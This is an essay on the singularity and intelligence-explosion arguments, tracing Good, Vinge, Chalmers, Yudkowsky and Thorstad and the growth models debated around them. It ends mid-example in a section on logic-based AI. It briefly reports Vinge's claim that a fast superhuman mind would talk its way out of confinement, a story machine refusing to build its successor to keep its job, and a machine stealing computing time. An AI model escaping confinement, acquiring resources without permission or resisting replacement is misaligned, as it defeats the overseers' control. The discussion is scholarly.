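# The Singularity, AI Self-Improvement and Formal Reasoning as a Measure of Machine Intelligence

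## What the singularity means and where the idea came from

The technological singularity is the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and goes on to improve itself beyond human understanding. The argument is that a machine more intelligent than its makers could design a better machine than they can, and that machine could then design an even better one.

The idea developed between the late 1950s and the early 1990s, mostly outside academic philosophy and surprisingly often in passing remarks. The word goes back to a conversation with the mathematician John von Neumann. The argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, and the modern use of the word comes from Vernor Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. They did not all mean the same thing, and people who speak of "the singularity" today may have any of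 their meanings in mind.

### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

The earliest trace of the idea is a sentence in *John von Neumann*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live. He wrote that these gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Ulam put other remarks of von Neumann's in quotation marks but not this one, so it is not certain which man supplied the word "singularity".

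It is a little odd that the sentence doesn't mention thinking machines, because von Neumann spent his last years on a theory of automata, which Ulam describes elsewhere in the same obituary. The worry was about technology in general. Von Neumann's 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?* argued that the industrial revolution had reached an absolute limit, though not a limit on progress as such. Earlier technologies had been able to spread into ever wider geographical and political room, and this safety factor had run out. Von Neumann's record as a forecaster was mixed. Ulam found his guesses about the Second World War amazingly accurate, but adds that the calamity von Neumann thought extremely likely soon afterwards did not come.

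Good introduced the idea of a machine that designs better machines. He had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the war, and in December 1958 he lectured at an IBM research laboratory on the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's early network of artificial neurons that learns to sort what it is shown. IBM issued the lecture the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Near the end, he wrote that once somebody had built a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, its owners could use it to design an even better one, and an "explosion" would clearly occur. People would hand every problem of science and technology over to machines and would no longer need to work. The result could be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so he thought the important thing was to give them the aim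 of serving human beings.

The same page contains a second idea, which has persisted. Good thought that a mechanical brain would probably not be of much use until it came close to a "critical size", and that there would then be only a very short interval between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He concluded that researchers should keep simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, because that work would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build a really useful artificial brain within the next hundred years. If so, he estimated that it would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, which gives a date between about 1972 and 1989.

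Six years later, Good (1965) gave the argument its usual form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

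The later paper's main advance on the 1959 report is its definition of the machine. The 1959 report described the machine only as "good enough", without specifying for what. In the later paper, the machine is by definition better than we are at designing machines, so the first step of the argument needs no evidence. The argument still depends on whether anybody can build such a machine, and whether each improved machine can again find a way to improve on itself. The philosopher David Chalmers later split the argument into numbered premises to make those two questions explicit.

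Good briefly answered two objections. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, because producing human brains the usual way is easier. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost, a figure he did not support. The other objection came from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment, which extends the idea to machines that rebuild themselves as well as those that build others.

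He expected the ultraintelligent machine to be a very large artificial neural network that ran many operations in parallel and learned as a child does, from reward and punishment. An ordinary computer attached to it would handle "the more formalizable operations". He thought it very possible that scientific imagination depends more on natural language, or something like it, than on formal logic. So the man who first argued for an intelligence explosion did not expect formal reasoning to drive it. He also thought an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not exist within the twentieth century, but none was built.

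Vinge gave the idea its name. He first used the word in print in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, and later recalled that it had occurred to him on a panel the year before. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction includes both the passage and the recollection in its entry *Singularity*. The *Omni* piece likens the arrival of intelligences greater than our own to the "knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". In it Vinge complained, partly as a novelist, that a writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now had to put a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to remain intelligible.

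Vinge gave the full statement ten years later, at a symposium sponsored by NASA. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and named four ways this might happen. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks might do so together with their users. The connection between person and computer might become so close that the user counts as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. Only the first of these is artificial intelligence in the ordinary sense. Vinge thought that merging people with computers and networks, which he called "intelligence amplification", would be easier because the hardest problems of development have already been solved in human beings.

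Vinge expected rapid change to follow, whichever route came first, and he based this on an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows. People can test ideas in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such tests at far higher speeds would be as different from us as we are from animals. At that point, Vinge wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

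Vinge distinguished his idea from those of von Neumann and Good. He thought von Neumann was still describing normal progress, whereas he considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity. Good, in his view, had described the runaway growth of machine intelligence but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would be nobody's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. This is a little hard on Good, who raised the possibility of extermination in 1959 and wrote in 1965 that the human race might become redundant, though he gave each thought only a sentence.

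Vinge also distinguished between "weak" and "strong" superhumanity, a distinction that many later writers blur. A weakly superhuman mind is like ours but runs faster. Vinge introduced the idea in arguing that nobody could keep such a mind locked up. A prisoner who thought a million times faster than his jailers would have about nineteen thousand years of thought for each week of theirs, and would sooner or later come up with "helpful advice" that set him free. A strongly superhuman mind differs from ours in kind. Vinge admitted that he could not say precisely what it would be like, but he illustrated the difference with a dog's mind run at very high speed. He plainly thought that a thousand years of life as a dog would not add up to one human insight, though he allowed that rewiring the dog's mind first might give a different result. He said that most speculation about superintelligence rests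 on the weak kind, but that the strong kind is the better guide to the world after the singularity.

Vinge was more specific about timing than most. A correspondent had reminded him that AI enthusiasts had spent three decades promising results in thirty years, so he gave dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a window that is still open. He based this prediction largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he described how it could be wrong. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had each argued against the possibility of machine minds, and either might be right. The brain might also be a much more powerful computer than people supposed. At a workshop in 1992, a minority of participants put the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single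 neurons do far more computing than usually estimated. If so, Vinge thought, computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

In any of these cases, Vinge wrote, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. People would have some very powerful machines, but nothing would "wake up", and the period would probably look like a golden age. This is Good's argument in reverse, since the singularity does not arrive if machines do not take over the design of machines. Vinge returned to this possibility in a 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, where he also defined the singularity as the point after which events are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm. But he believed that if the singularity could happen, it would, because each step in automation brings such a great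 advantage that a government that banned it would only ensure that someone else got there first.

### Three senses of one word

By the 2000s, "singularity" referred to at least three different claims. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished them and complained that people kept conflating them.

Accelerating change is the sense that Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, made popular with his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In this sense, each technology helps people build the next, so the pace of change keeps rising, and anyone who plots the right curves can predict roughly when a given invention will arrive. The entry on the subject at LessWrong, an online forum, lists the usual curves: Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), internet speed, gene sequencing and the resolution of brain scans. It gives Kurzweil's date as 2045. *The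 Singularity Is Far*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, summarizes Kurzweil as expecting people to transcend biology and upload their brains to computers by around then. Of the three senses, this is the closest to what Ulam reported. It doesn't require machines that design machines, since human researchers with steadily better tools could keep a curve rising for a long time.

A second sense is unpredictability, which Yudkowsky calls the "event horizon" and credits to Vinge. The strong form of the claim is that you would have to be at least as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it would do, just as you would have to play chess as well as IBM's Deep Blue to know its next move. The chess example gives this claim only limited support, because a spectator who cannot foresee one of Deep Blue's moves can still predict, with some confidence, that it will win. Vinge did not hold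 to the strong form either. In the same essay in which he says our models will fail, he describes superhuman minds that exchange thoughts at enormous bandwidth and copy and merge parts of themselves.

The singularity can also mean an intelligence explosion, Good's sense, in which intelligence is used to produce more intelligence. Yudkowsky compares the strong version to a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement leads to 0.9 of another, a single initial improvement yields ten in all and the process dies out. At 1.1, the process continues indefinitely, and the fiftieth round alone brings more than a hundred improvements. A person can therefore accept that machines will help to improve machines and still doubt that an explosion will follow.

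Yudkowsky points out that the three claims support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. Someone who extends Moore's law to predict the world of 2099 assumes that the future after superhuman intelligence is predictable and that progress will follow the same curve once machines are doing the research. Each of the other two schools rejects one of these assumptions.

The subject here is the intelligence explosion. From now on, "singularity" means the point at which that process takes machines past human intelligence and beyond human understanding. Recent writers have divided the explosion further by how much of the work machines must take over. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a "software" explosion that needs only better programs to keep progress accelerating.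 The second type also needs AI to improve chip technology, and the third, a "full-stack" explosion, needs AI to improve chip production as well. The software loop will probably become automatic first, since training a new model takes far less time than building a factory.

Some critics think people should stop using the word "singularity" because it has no clear literal sense. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is not well-behaved, such as x = 0 for the function 1/x. The exponential curves common in books on the subject have no such point, because 2^t is finite at every date t. A quantity must grow faster than exponentially to reach infinity at a definite date. For example, if its growth rate is proportional to its square, so that dy/dt = ky², one solution is y = 1/(k(T − t)), which grows without limit as t approaches T.

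Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, describes a case that would meet this strict standard. Suppose each generation of machines needs two years of its own thinking time to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. By an outside clock, the generations take two years, then one, then six months, and so on, and the infinite series finishes in four years, with speed and intelligence beyond every finite level. Chalmers grants that physical law forbids this. In the loose sense, "singularity" means only very rapid, transformative progress. The critics object that the evidence for such progress fits an S-shaped curve as well as an exponential one, since the two look much alike until the S-curve begins to flatten.

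That objection works well against accelerating change, but it is much weaker against Good's argument, which doesn't extrapolate a curve or require anything to become infinite. The argument requires only that machines pass human ability and keep improving for some distance. For this reason, Chalmers reserves the word "singularity" for the process Good described, whether or not anything in it speeds up without limit. Critics can still fairly ask how far that process would go before levelling off, but rejecting the word doesn't refute the argument.

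### Formal systems, proofs and Turing machines

Several disputes over Good's process depend on what a machine can prove or compute, and they use four concepts from mathematical logic.

A formal system consists of a precise language, some sentences in that language that serve as axioms, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. One example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms describe zero, the "next number" operation S, addition, multiplication and induction.

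A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A program can therefore check a proof without understanding the subject. For example, if Sx is the number after x, the axioms x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y) give S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0) = SS0, or 1 + 1 = 2.

A Turing machine is Alan Turing's model of a computer. It follows a finite table of instructions to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape, one square at a time. For example, a Turing machine can add 1 to a binary number by starting at the last digit and moving left, changing each 1 to 0 until it reaches a 0 or a blank, which it changes to 1. Running a Turing machine faster does not change which problems it can solve, so speed alone does not move it to a higher computational class.

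Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem (1931) applies to formal systems that contain basic arithmetic and whose axioms a machine could list. If such a system is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a sentence and its negation, there is a sentence of arithmetic that it can neither prove nor refute. This form of the theorem includes a later refinement by J. B. Rosser. For Peano arithmetic, Gödel's method produces a sentence G that is true exactly when Peano arithmetic has no proof of G. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it has no such proof, so G is true. A mathematician can add G as an axiom, but the resulting stronger system has an unprovable sentence of its own.

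## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

Good called the explosion unquestionable. In 2010 Chalmers rewrote the argument as a list of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. In outline:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

If all three premises are true, there will be AI++. "AI" here means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" means a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" means a machine at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The second premise is therefore stronger than it seems, since it requires going from average human intelligence to beyond that of the most intelligent human.

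Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. These timescales are long compared with other forecasts in the field. Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030, and Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that a singularity would occur by 2021, though he later dropped the estimate. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100. He distrusted forecasts based on faster hardware because he thought finding the right algorithms was the harder problem, and that nobody had come close to solving it.

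Each premise also includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational, because people or machines may not want to build successors, or may stop others from building them. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely, though he doubts that a ban could last forever. When he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

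Chalmers does not count everything that prevents a singularity as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion nearly empty. But he admits that resource limits are hard to classify. A shortage of computing power might keep a machine from using its ability to design a better machine, or it might mean that the machine never had that ability. In the first case, the shortage is a defeater, so a critic who expects resources to run out can accept all three premises and still expect no explosion.

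### Reaching human level and passing it

Chalmers supports the first premise mainly by appealing to brain emulation. He argues that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws, and that people will eventually be able to simulate its inner workings closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour. The result will be AI. Searle and the philosopher Ned Block object that such a copy might have no mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by stipulating that "intelligence" refers only to behaviour, since a machine with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

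Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argue that no ordinary program could match human thought, but the argument for an intelligence explosion does not require one. If brains use unusual quantum processes, as Penrose believes, engineers might build devices that use them too. The remaining objection is that something nonphysical helps to drive human behaviour and that nobody can reproduce it. Chalmers, who has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, finds little evidence for this stronger claim but does not consider the matter settled.

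His other support is evolution, which produced human-level intelligence without foresight. People have foresight, so they should be able to produce it much faster. In one of the 26 commentaries that the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published on the 2010 paper, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out a selection effect. Intelligent observers always find themselves in a place where intelligence evolved, even if that happens almost nowhere in the universe, so our existence is weak evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers agreed that the evolution of intelligence in octopuses is better evidence, because it did not have to happen for us to be here. He still moved the evolutionary argument to a secondary role.

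The first premise therefore depends on emulation. Chalmers expected simulations of individual cells and their connections by the end of this century. He allowed another century for whatever else in the brain's structure matters, and one more for a body and surroundings. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates".

Chalmers bases the second premise on the idea of an extendible method, meaning a method of producing intelligence that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not extendible in this sense, but programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably are, since programmers nearly always find ways to improve a program once it exists. So if one of these methods produces AI, AI+ should soon follow.

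The two premises fit together awkwardly, because emulation gives the best support for the first but is not an extendible method. Past a certain point, copying a brain more faithfully does not make the copy more intelligent. Chalmers acknowledges this and answers that emulations would help people find a method that does extend. Researchers could run them on faster hardware or in large groups, alter them, or use them to learn how thinking works. This is plausible, but the second premise then needs a discovery that the argument for the first does not supply.

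An opponent could also say that human beings happen to be at a peak, with no easy path to anything more intelligent, or that we can create intelligence only up to exactly our own level. Chalmers thinks neither is very likely, because it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had recently reached the peak. He also made the point in Edge's *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, where he described the hundred billion or so human minds that have existed as "the tiniest corner" of the space of possible minds. This doesn't quite prove his point, since a space can be very large without containing many minds more intelligent than ours.

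### The proportionality thesis

The third premise is Good's own argument, and Chalmers states it as a chain. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, let AI₀ be its maker, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. Each machine AIₙ then makes AIₙ₊₁, which is more intelligent by at least δ. If every machine in the chain can make the next one, the chain eventually reaches AI++. The proportionality thesis is supposed to guarantee that each machine can do so. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

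Chalmers also gives a version that avoids the word "intelligence". Let G(x) be system x's score for some ability, such as programming, and G′(x) the highest score of any system that x could build. The ability is self-amplifying if we can build something that scores higher than we do and, from then on, multiplying G by some factor multiplies G′ by at least the same factor. Suppose that we score 100 and the best system we can build scores 110. That system scores 1.1 times as high as we do, so the best system it can build scores at least 1.1 times 110, or 121. The next scores at least 133.1, and after 49 generations the score is more than a hundred times ours.

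If a hundredfold gain is enough for AI++, the thesis has to hold for only 49 successive gains of 10%, and only for some type of system that people can build. But an explosion in programming ability interests most people only if it brings other abilities with it. Chalmers expects high scores to correlate more with calculation than with wisdom, and more with science than with happiness. He adds that the link can be indirect, since a brilliant designer could be good at designing happy systems without being happy.

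The argument depends heavily on the proportionality thesis, as a parody shows. After a talk in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience suggested to Chalmers that the argument applies to teaching as well. A superteacher would be someone we have taught to teach better than every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would leave present-day education far behind. Hardly anyone would believe this. It is unclear whether we can train a superteacher at all, and a teacher who is 10% better than a colleague does not necessarily produce pupils who teach 10% better. The brain's limited capacity probably brings diminishing returns as well.

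A defender of Good can reply that engineers can rebuild a machine, while teachers have to work with the brains their pupils have. That may well be right, but it is a claim about engineering. Good's wording doesn't establish it, since the argument about teachers uses the same wording and isn't convincing.

### What the argument measures

Both versions of the chain need a scale for comparing very different minds. The philosopher Daniel Dennett complained in his commentary that any measure of intelligence people devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it is meant to measure. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion on that scale would still matter enormously. He added that the argument may also work with a less human-centred measure.

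This answers Dennett, but Chalmers had himself raised a more technical difficulty. If the argument succeeds on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another. If the scores 100, 110, 121 and 133.1 are replaced with their logarithms to base 10, they become 2, 2.041, 2.083 and 2.124. The machines are the same, but the percentage gain now shrinks with each generation, so the gains are no longer proportionate. Chalmers therefore restricts the argument to scales that fit our intuitive sense of intelligence. But our intuitions fail above the human level, where the argument needs them. People can agree that Einstein was more intelligent than a mouse, but nobody has a firm sense of what would make a machine 1.1 times as intelligent as Einstein.

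Chalmers had assumed that speed and intelligence are independent, so that a mind that merely runs faster does not become more intelligent. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter objected that the two are hard to separate, and Chalmers agreed. Chalmers gives the example of a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses over five years. Its thinking need involve nothing new except speed and numbers, but he would place it at least as far above us as we are above dogs. Vinge had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from his example of a dog's mind running at high speed. Chalmers suggests separating gains in speed from gains in algorithms, which is easier, and then choosing which of them to call intelligence.

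The economist Robin Hanson thought the conclusion too weak to be interesting. He pointed out that IQ scores already rise by about three points a decade and that human culture develops too, so intelligence would eventually reach any level. Chalmers replied that he was talking about centuries. At three points a decade, people would gain 90 points in 300 years, which might match AI+ but is far smaller than the gap between a person and a mouse.

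### Gains that shrink and gains that speed up

Some simple sums show what the chain does under different assumptions. Let human intelligence be 100 on some scale and let AI++ be 10,000.

| Gain per generation | Time per generation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points, then 5, 2.5, and so on | any | never reaches 120 |
| 10 points | 1 year | 200 after 10 years; 10,000 after 990 years |
| 10% | 1 year | 259 after 10 years; 10,000 after 49 years |
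| 10 points | 1 year, then 6 months, 3 months, and so on | passes every level within 2 years |

By Chalmers's account, McDermott's (2012) symposium paper, *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers*, objects that the argument is unsound because a series of gains will reach a limit if each is exponentially smaller than the one before. Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked a definition, which requires each machine in the chain to exceed its maker by at least the fixed amount δ. A series of gains that are all at least δ cannot converge.

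Chalmers is right about the logic, but defining δ does not guarantee that the machines can be built. If the best machine we can make scores 110, then δ is 10. If the best that machine can make scores 115, the gain is too small to count, and AI₂ does not exist. The sequence stops after the first machine because the premise that each machine makes the next is false. McDermott therefore had a good reason to doubt a premise, but he presented it as a fault in the reasoning. Chalmers accepts that people can question the premise. In 2010 he had himself described gains of 10%, 5% and 2.5% as one way the proportionality thesis might fail.

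McDermott also objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers answered that the argument needs only a small extension, to get from AI to AI+, and that more intelligent machines will then find better methods. One reason he gave for expecting this is that small differences in ability among designers seem to produce large differences in what they design. Alan Turing designed a computer, for example, while the average person designs nothing comparable. Another is that designers can sometimes see a better design that is very different from the current one and go straight to it, instead of improving by small steps. But he was disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries concentrated on the proportionality thesis, because he suspected that the whole argument might depend on it.

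The last row of the table looks the most dramatic, but each gain in it is modest. The growth is explosive only because the intervals between gains keep shrinking. After 49 gains the machine would score only 590 and would have about a twentieth of a microsecond to design its successor. Nobody expects this to happen, so the question is how short a generation can get.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, to illustrate the importance of timing. Each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 neutrons in the next round. The neutron count doubled every two minutes, and the team shut the pile down after 28 minutes. The growth was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late, by the decay of fission products. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases almost immediately,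 had multiplied by 1.0006 on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

In Yudkowsky's comparison, a machine is "prompt critical" if it can keep reinvesting its gains without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. It might rewrite its own software, or buy or steal time on existing computers. He compares three views of the returns on such reinvestment:

- The process may fizzle. In many computing problems, exponentially more work brings only a linear gain. If work w improves a machine by log(w), then 1,000 units bring a gain of 3, and adding that gain to the work raises the next result only to about 3.001.
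- It may burn steadily. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades while clever people reinvested what they discovered, and machines may simply join in. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who predicted that the economy would come to double every month to every year.
- It may explode. Human ancestors did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. And people have never been able to spend the profits of science on larger or faster brains, which machines could do.

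The dispute is hard to settle partly because the evidence for these views comes from different sources. The evolutionary record is about how natural selection improves brains, and Yudkowsky calls his own summary of it "incredibly oversimplified". He proposed that each side write down its assumed returns as a formula and test it against history.

### The economists' equation

Economists already had a suitable formula. Charles Jones published it in 1995 to describe technology in general, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains how recent writers have adapted it to AI. If S is the level of software, L the amount of research labour and a a constant, then

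dS/dt = a · L^λ · S^(1−β).

The exponent λ (lambda) is the return to research effort. It is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make twice as much progress. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

Now let the software do the research. The amount of labour is then the computing power C multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it, so L = C · S. Substituting this gives

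dS/dt = a · C^λ · S^(1+λ−β).

If C stays constant, the percentage growth rate of S is proportional to S^(λ−β). Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows down if λ is smaller. The ratio r = λ/β puts this in one number, with the dividing line at 1. (*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point.)

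Cases on either side of that line can differ much less over the first several doublings than in the long run. Suppose that λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of S takes a year. If β is 0.5, then r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, take about seven and a half years, and S reaches infinity in the equation after about fifteen years. If β is 0.8, then r is 0.75 and each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before. Ten doublings then take about twenty years, less than three times as long as in the first case, although S keeps growing at an ever lower percentage rate and never reaches infinity in a finite time.

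S also measures something narrower than intelligence. In this model, better software means more researchers of the same quality per chip. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the result an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and treats it as a lower bound, because the machines could also use their research to become more intelligent. The narrower measure makes the equation easier to test than Chalmers's premise, but the equation leaves out the step to AI++.

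The same paper shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. For any equation of the form dS/dt = f(S), the time needed to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(S) from the starting level upwards. If the integral is finite, as it is for f(S) = S², there is a mathematical singularity. For f(S) = S · log S, the integral is infinite. Software that follows this equation from a starting level of 10 reaches about 520 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and more than 10^20 after three, but its level is finite at every date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also notes that real feedback takes time, because somebody or something has to design, build and test each new system. If that generation time has a fixed minimum, growth cannot reach infinity in finite time, however quickly the gains grow.

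### Thorstad's case and the replies

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, gives the proportionality thesis the attention that Chalmers found lacking in 2012. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, but denies that anyone has good evidence for the growth that is supposed to follow. He thinks claims of such growth are extraordinary and need extraordinary evidence, because growth in nature and in the economy usually levels off. A famous model from 1960 extrapolated the growth of the world's population to infinity in 2026.

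Thorstad criticizes Chalmers's example of Turing, which he considers the only real evidence offered for the thesis. He points out that it is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries still remained, so it doesn't show whether returns stay high. Using the example this way also confuses intelligence with skill in design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing, but they did not design computers. Both points seem correct to me, and they leave the thesis with very little direct support.

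Thorstad also examines the fuller argument in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom takes a machine's rate of improvement to be the design effort put into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort that each further unit of improvement takes. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence I and recalcitrance is constant, then dI/dt is proportional to I and growth is exponential. To get an explosion, Bostrom supposes that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, which makes dI/dt proportional to I², so that intelligence goes to infinity in a finite time. He defends this by imagining that machines double in capacity every eighteen months under roughly constant effort, much as Moore's law might suggest. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, since the research needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

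That is a strong reply to Bostrom, but the same figure gives a much more favorable result in the economists' equation. When technology grows at a constant rate while effort rises, r equals the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of effort. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in those 43 years. An eighteenfold rise in effort is just over four doublings, so r is about 5. Although ideas became much harder to find, the returns would still have been high enough for growth to accelerate if the chips had been doing the research. This estimate covers only hardware over one period, so it is open to the same complaint about local evidence that Thorstad makes about Turing. But it shows that falling research productivity alone does not rule out acceleration. Thorstad's other examples, such as the fall from more than forty new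 drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s, also need to be converted into values of r before they count against an explosion.

Thorstad's argument about intelligence itself is harder to answer. Transistor counts rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and he doubts that anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. This result depends partly on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. But Thorstad asks for a measure that both grows exponentially and tracks the ability to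 design better machines, and the odds of winning at chess do not track that ability.

The growth Thorstad attacks is also faster than some of his opponents' arguments require. He remarks that even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and he treats this as too slow for an explosion. But Chalmers allows "decades" for the third premise, and twenty years is well within that.

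Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author have replied to Thorstad and other sceptics in a paper that the co-author summarises in *rebooting the singularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They separate a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one and argue that the weak version has much better support, faces weaker objections and is nearly as worrying for safety. They also defend the strong version with a mathematical model and data on machine learning. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly argues in its abstract that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could still change AI capabilities quickly enough to matter for safety.

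Estimates of r are much less certain than the equation makes them look. In the discussion under *rebooting the singularity*, a commenter pointed out that the draft gave r as 1.51 for software that solves linear programming problems, a standard kind of optimisation. The commenter read the middle estimate in the source, a 2024 study by Ege Erdil and colleagues, as 1.077. The draft also gave a 90% interval of 0.082 to 2.42, but the lower bound should have been 0.82. The co-author accepted the correction to the interval and explained that the draft should have used the study's simpler estimates, which seemed less prone to errors from the choice of model. Even the corrected interval includes values of r that imply either slowing or accelerating growth. Linear programming is also a very different task from designing a successor to a language model.

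Participants in the same discussion also disputed the assumption that L = C · S, which treats twice as many copies of an AI researcher as twice as much research. A critic argued that identical copies share the same blind spots, so a company staffed by copies of one engineer would be a "groupthink factory". *Rebooting the singularity*'s co-author compared copying a talented engineer, Ava, with hiring more people. New hires would come from a shrinking pool of talent and be worse on average than Ava, while her copies could work on different tasks and learn different things. The critic accepted this for a few copies but not for thousands, and an intelligence explosion would need a great many copies.

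Computing power raises the same kind of question, because the equation counts chips only as a means of running AI researchers, who also need chips for their experiments. Thorstad borrows a warning from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues that if nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the rest cannot speed up at all, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. How serious this limit is depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments. Suppose progress depends equally on research labour L and computing power C, both start at 1, and C stays fixed. If the two combine as 1/(½/L + ½/C), no amount of labour can more than double the rate of progress. If they combine as (½√L + ½√C)², a hundredfold increase in labour makes progress about thirty times as fast. In the first case, extra labour soon adds almost nothing, so the explosion can go no faster than factories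 can make chips.

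## Logic-based AI and its view of the singularity

Good expected a large neural network to start the intelligence explosion, with an ordinary computer attached to do the formal work. Logic-based AI, also called logicist AI, makes formal reasoning central. Its adherents want to give a machine its knowledge as sentences in a formal logic and have it draw conclusions by explicit inference, in steps that a person can read and check. John McCarthy, who named the field of artificial intelligence, described the first such machine at a symposium in England in November 1958, a few weeks before Good's lecture at IBM. His paper, published in 1959 as *Programs with Common Sense*, calls the hypothetical machine the Advice Taker.

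### A machine that takes advice

McCarthy's main example is a person who is sitting at a desk at home and wants to get to the airport. In a slightly simplified version, the machine starts with these sentences:

- at(I, desk), at(desk, home), at(car, home)
- at(home, county), at(airport, county)
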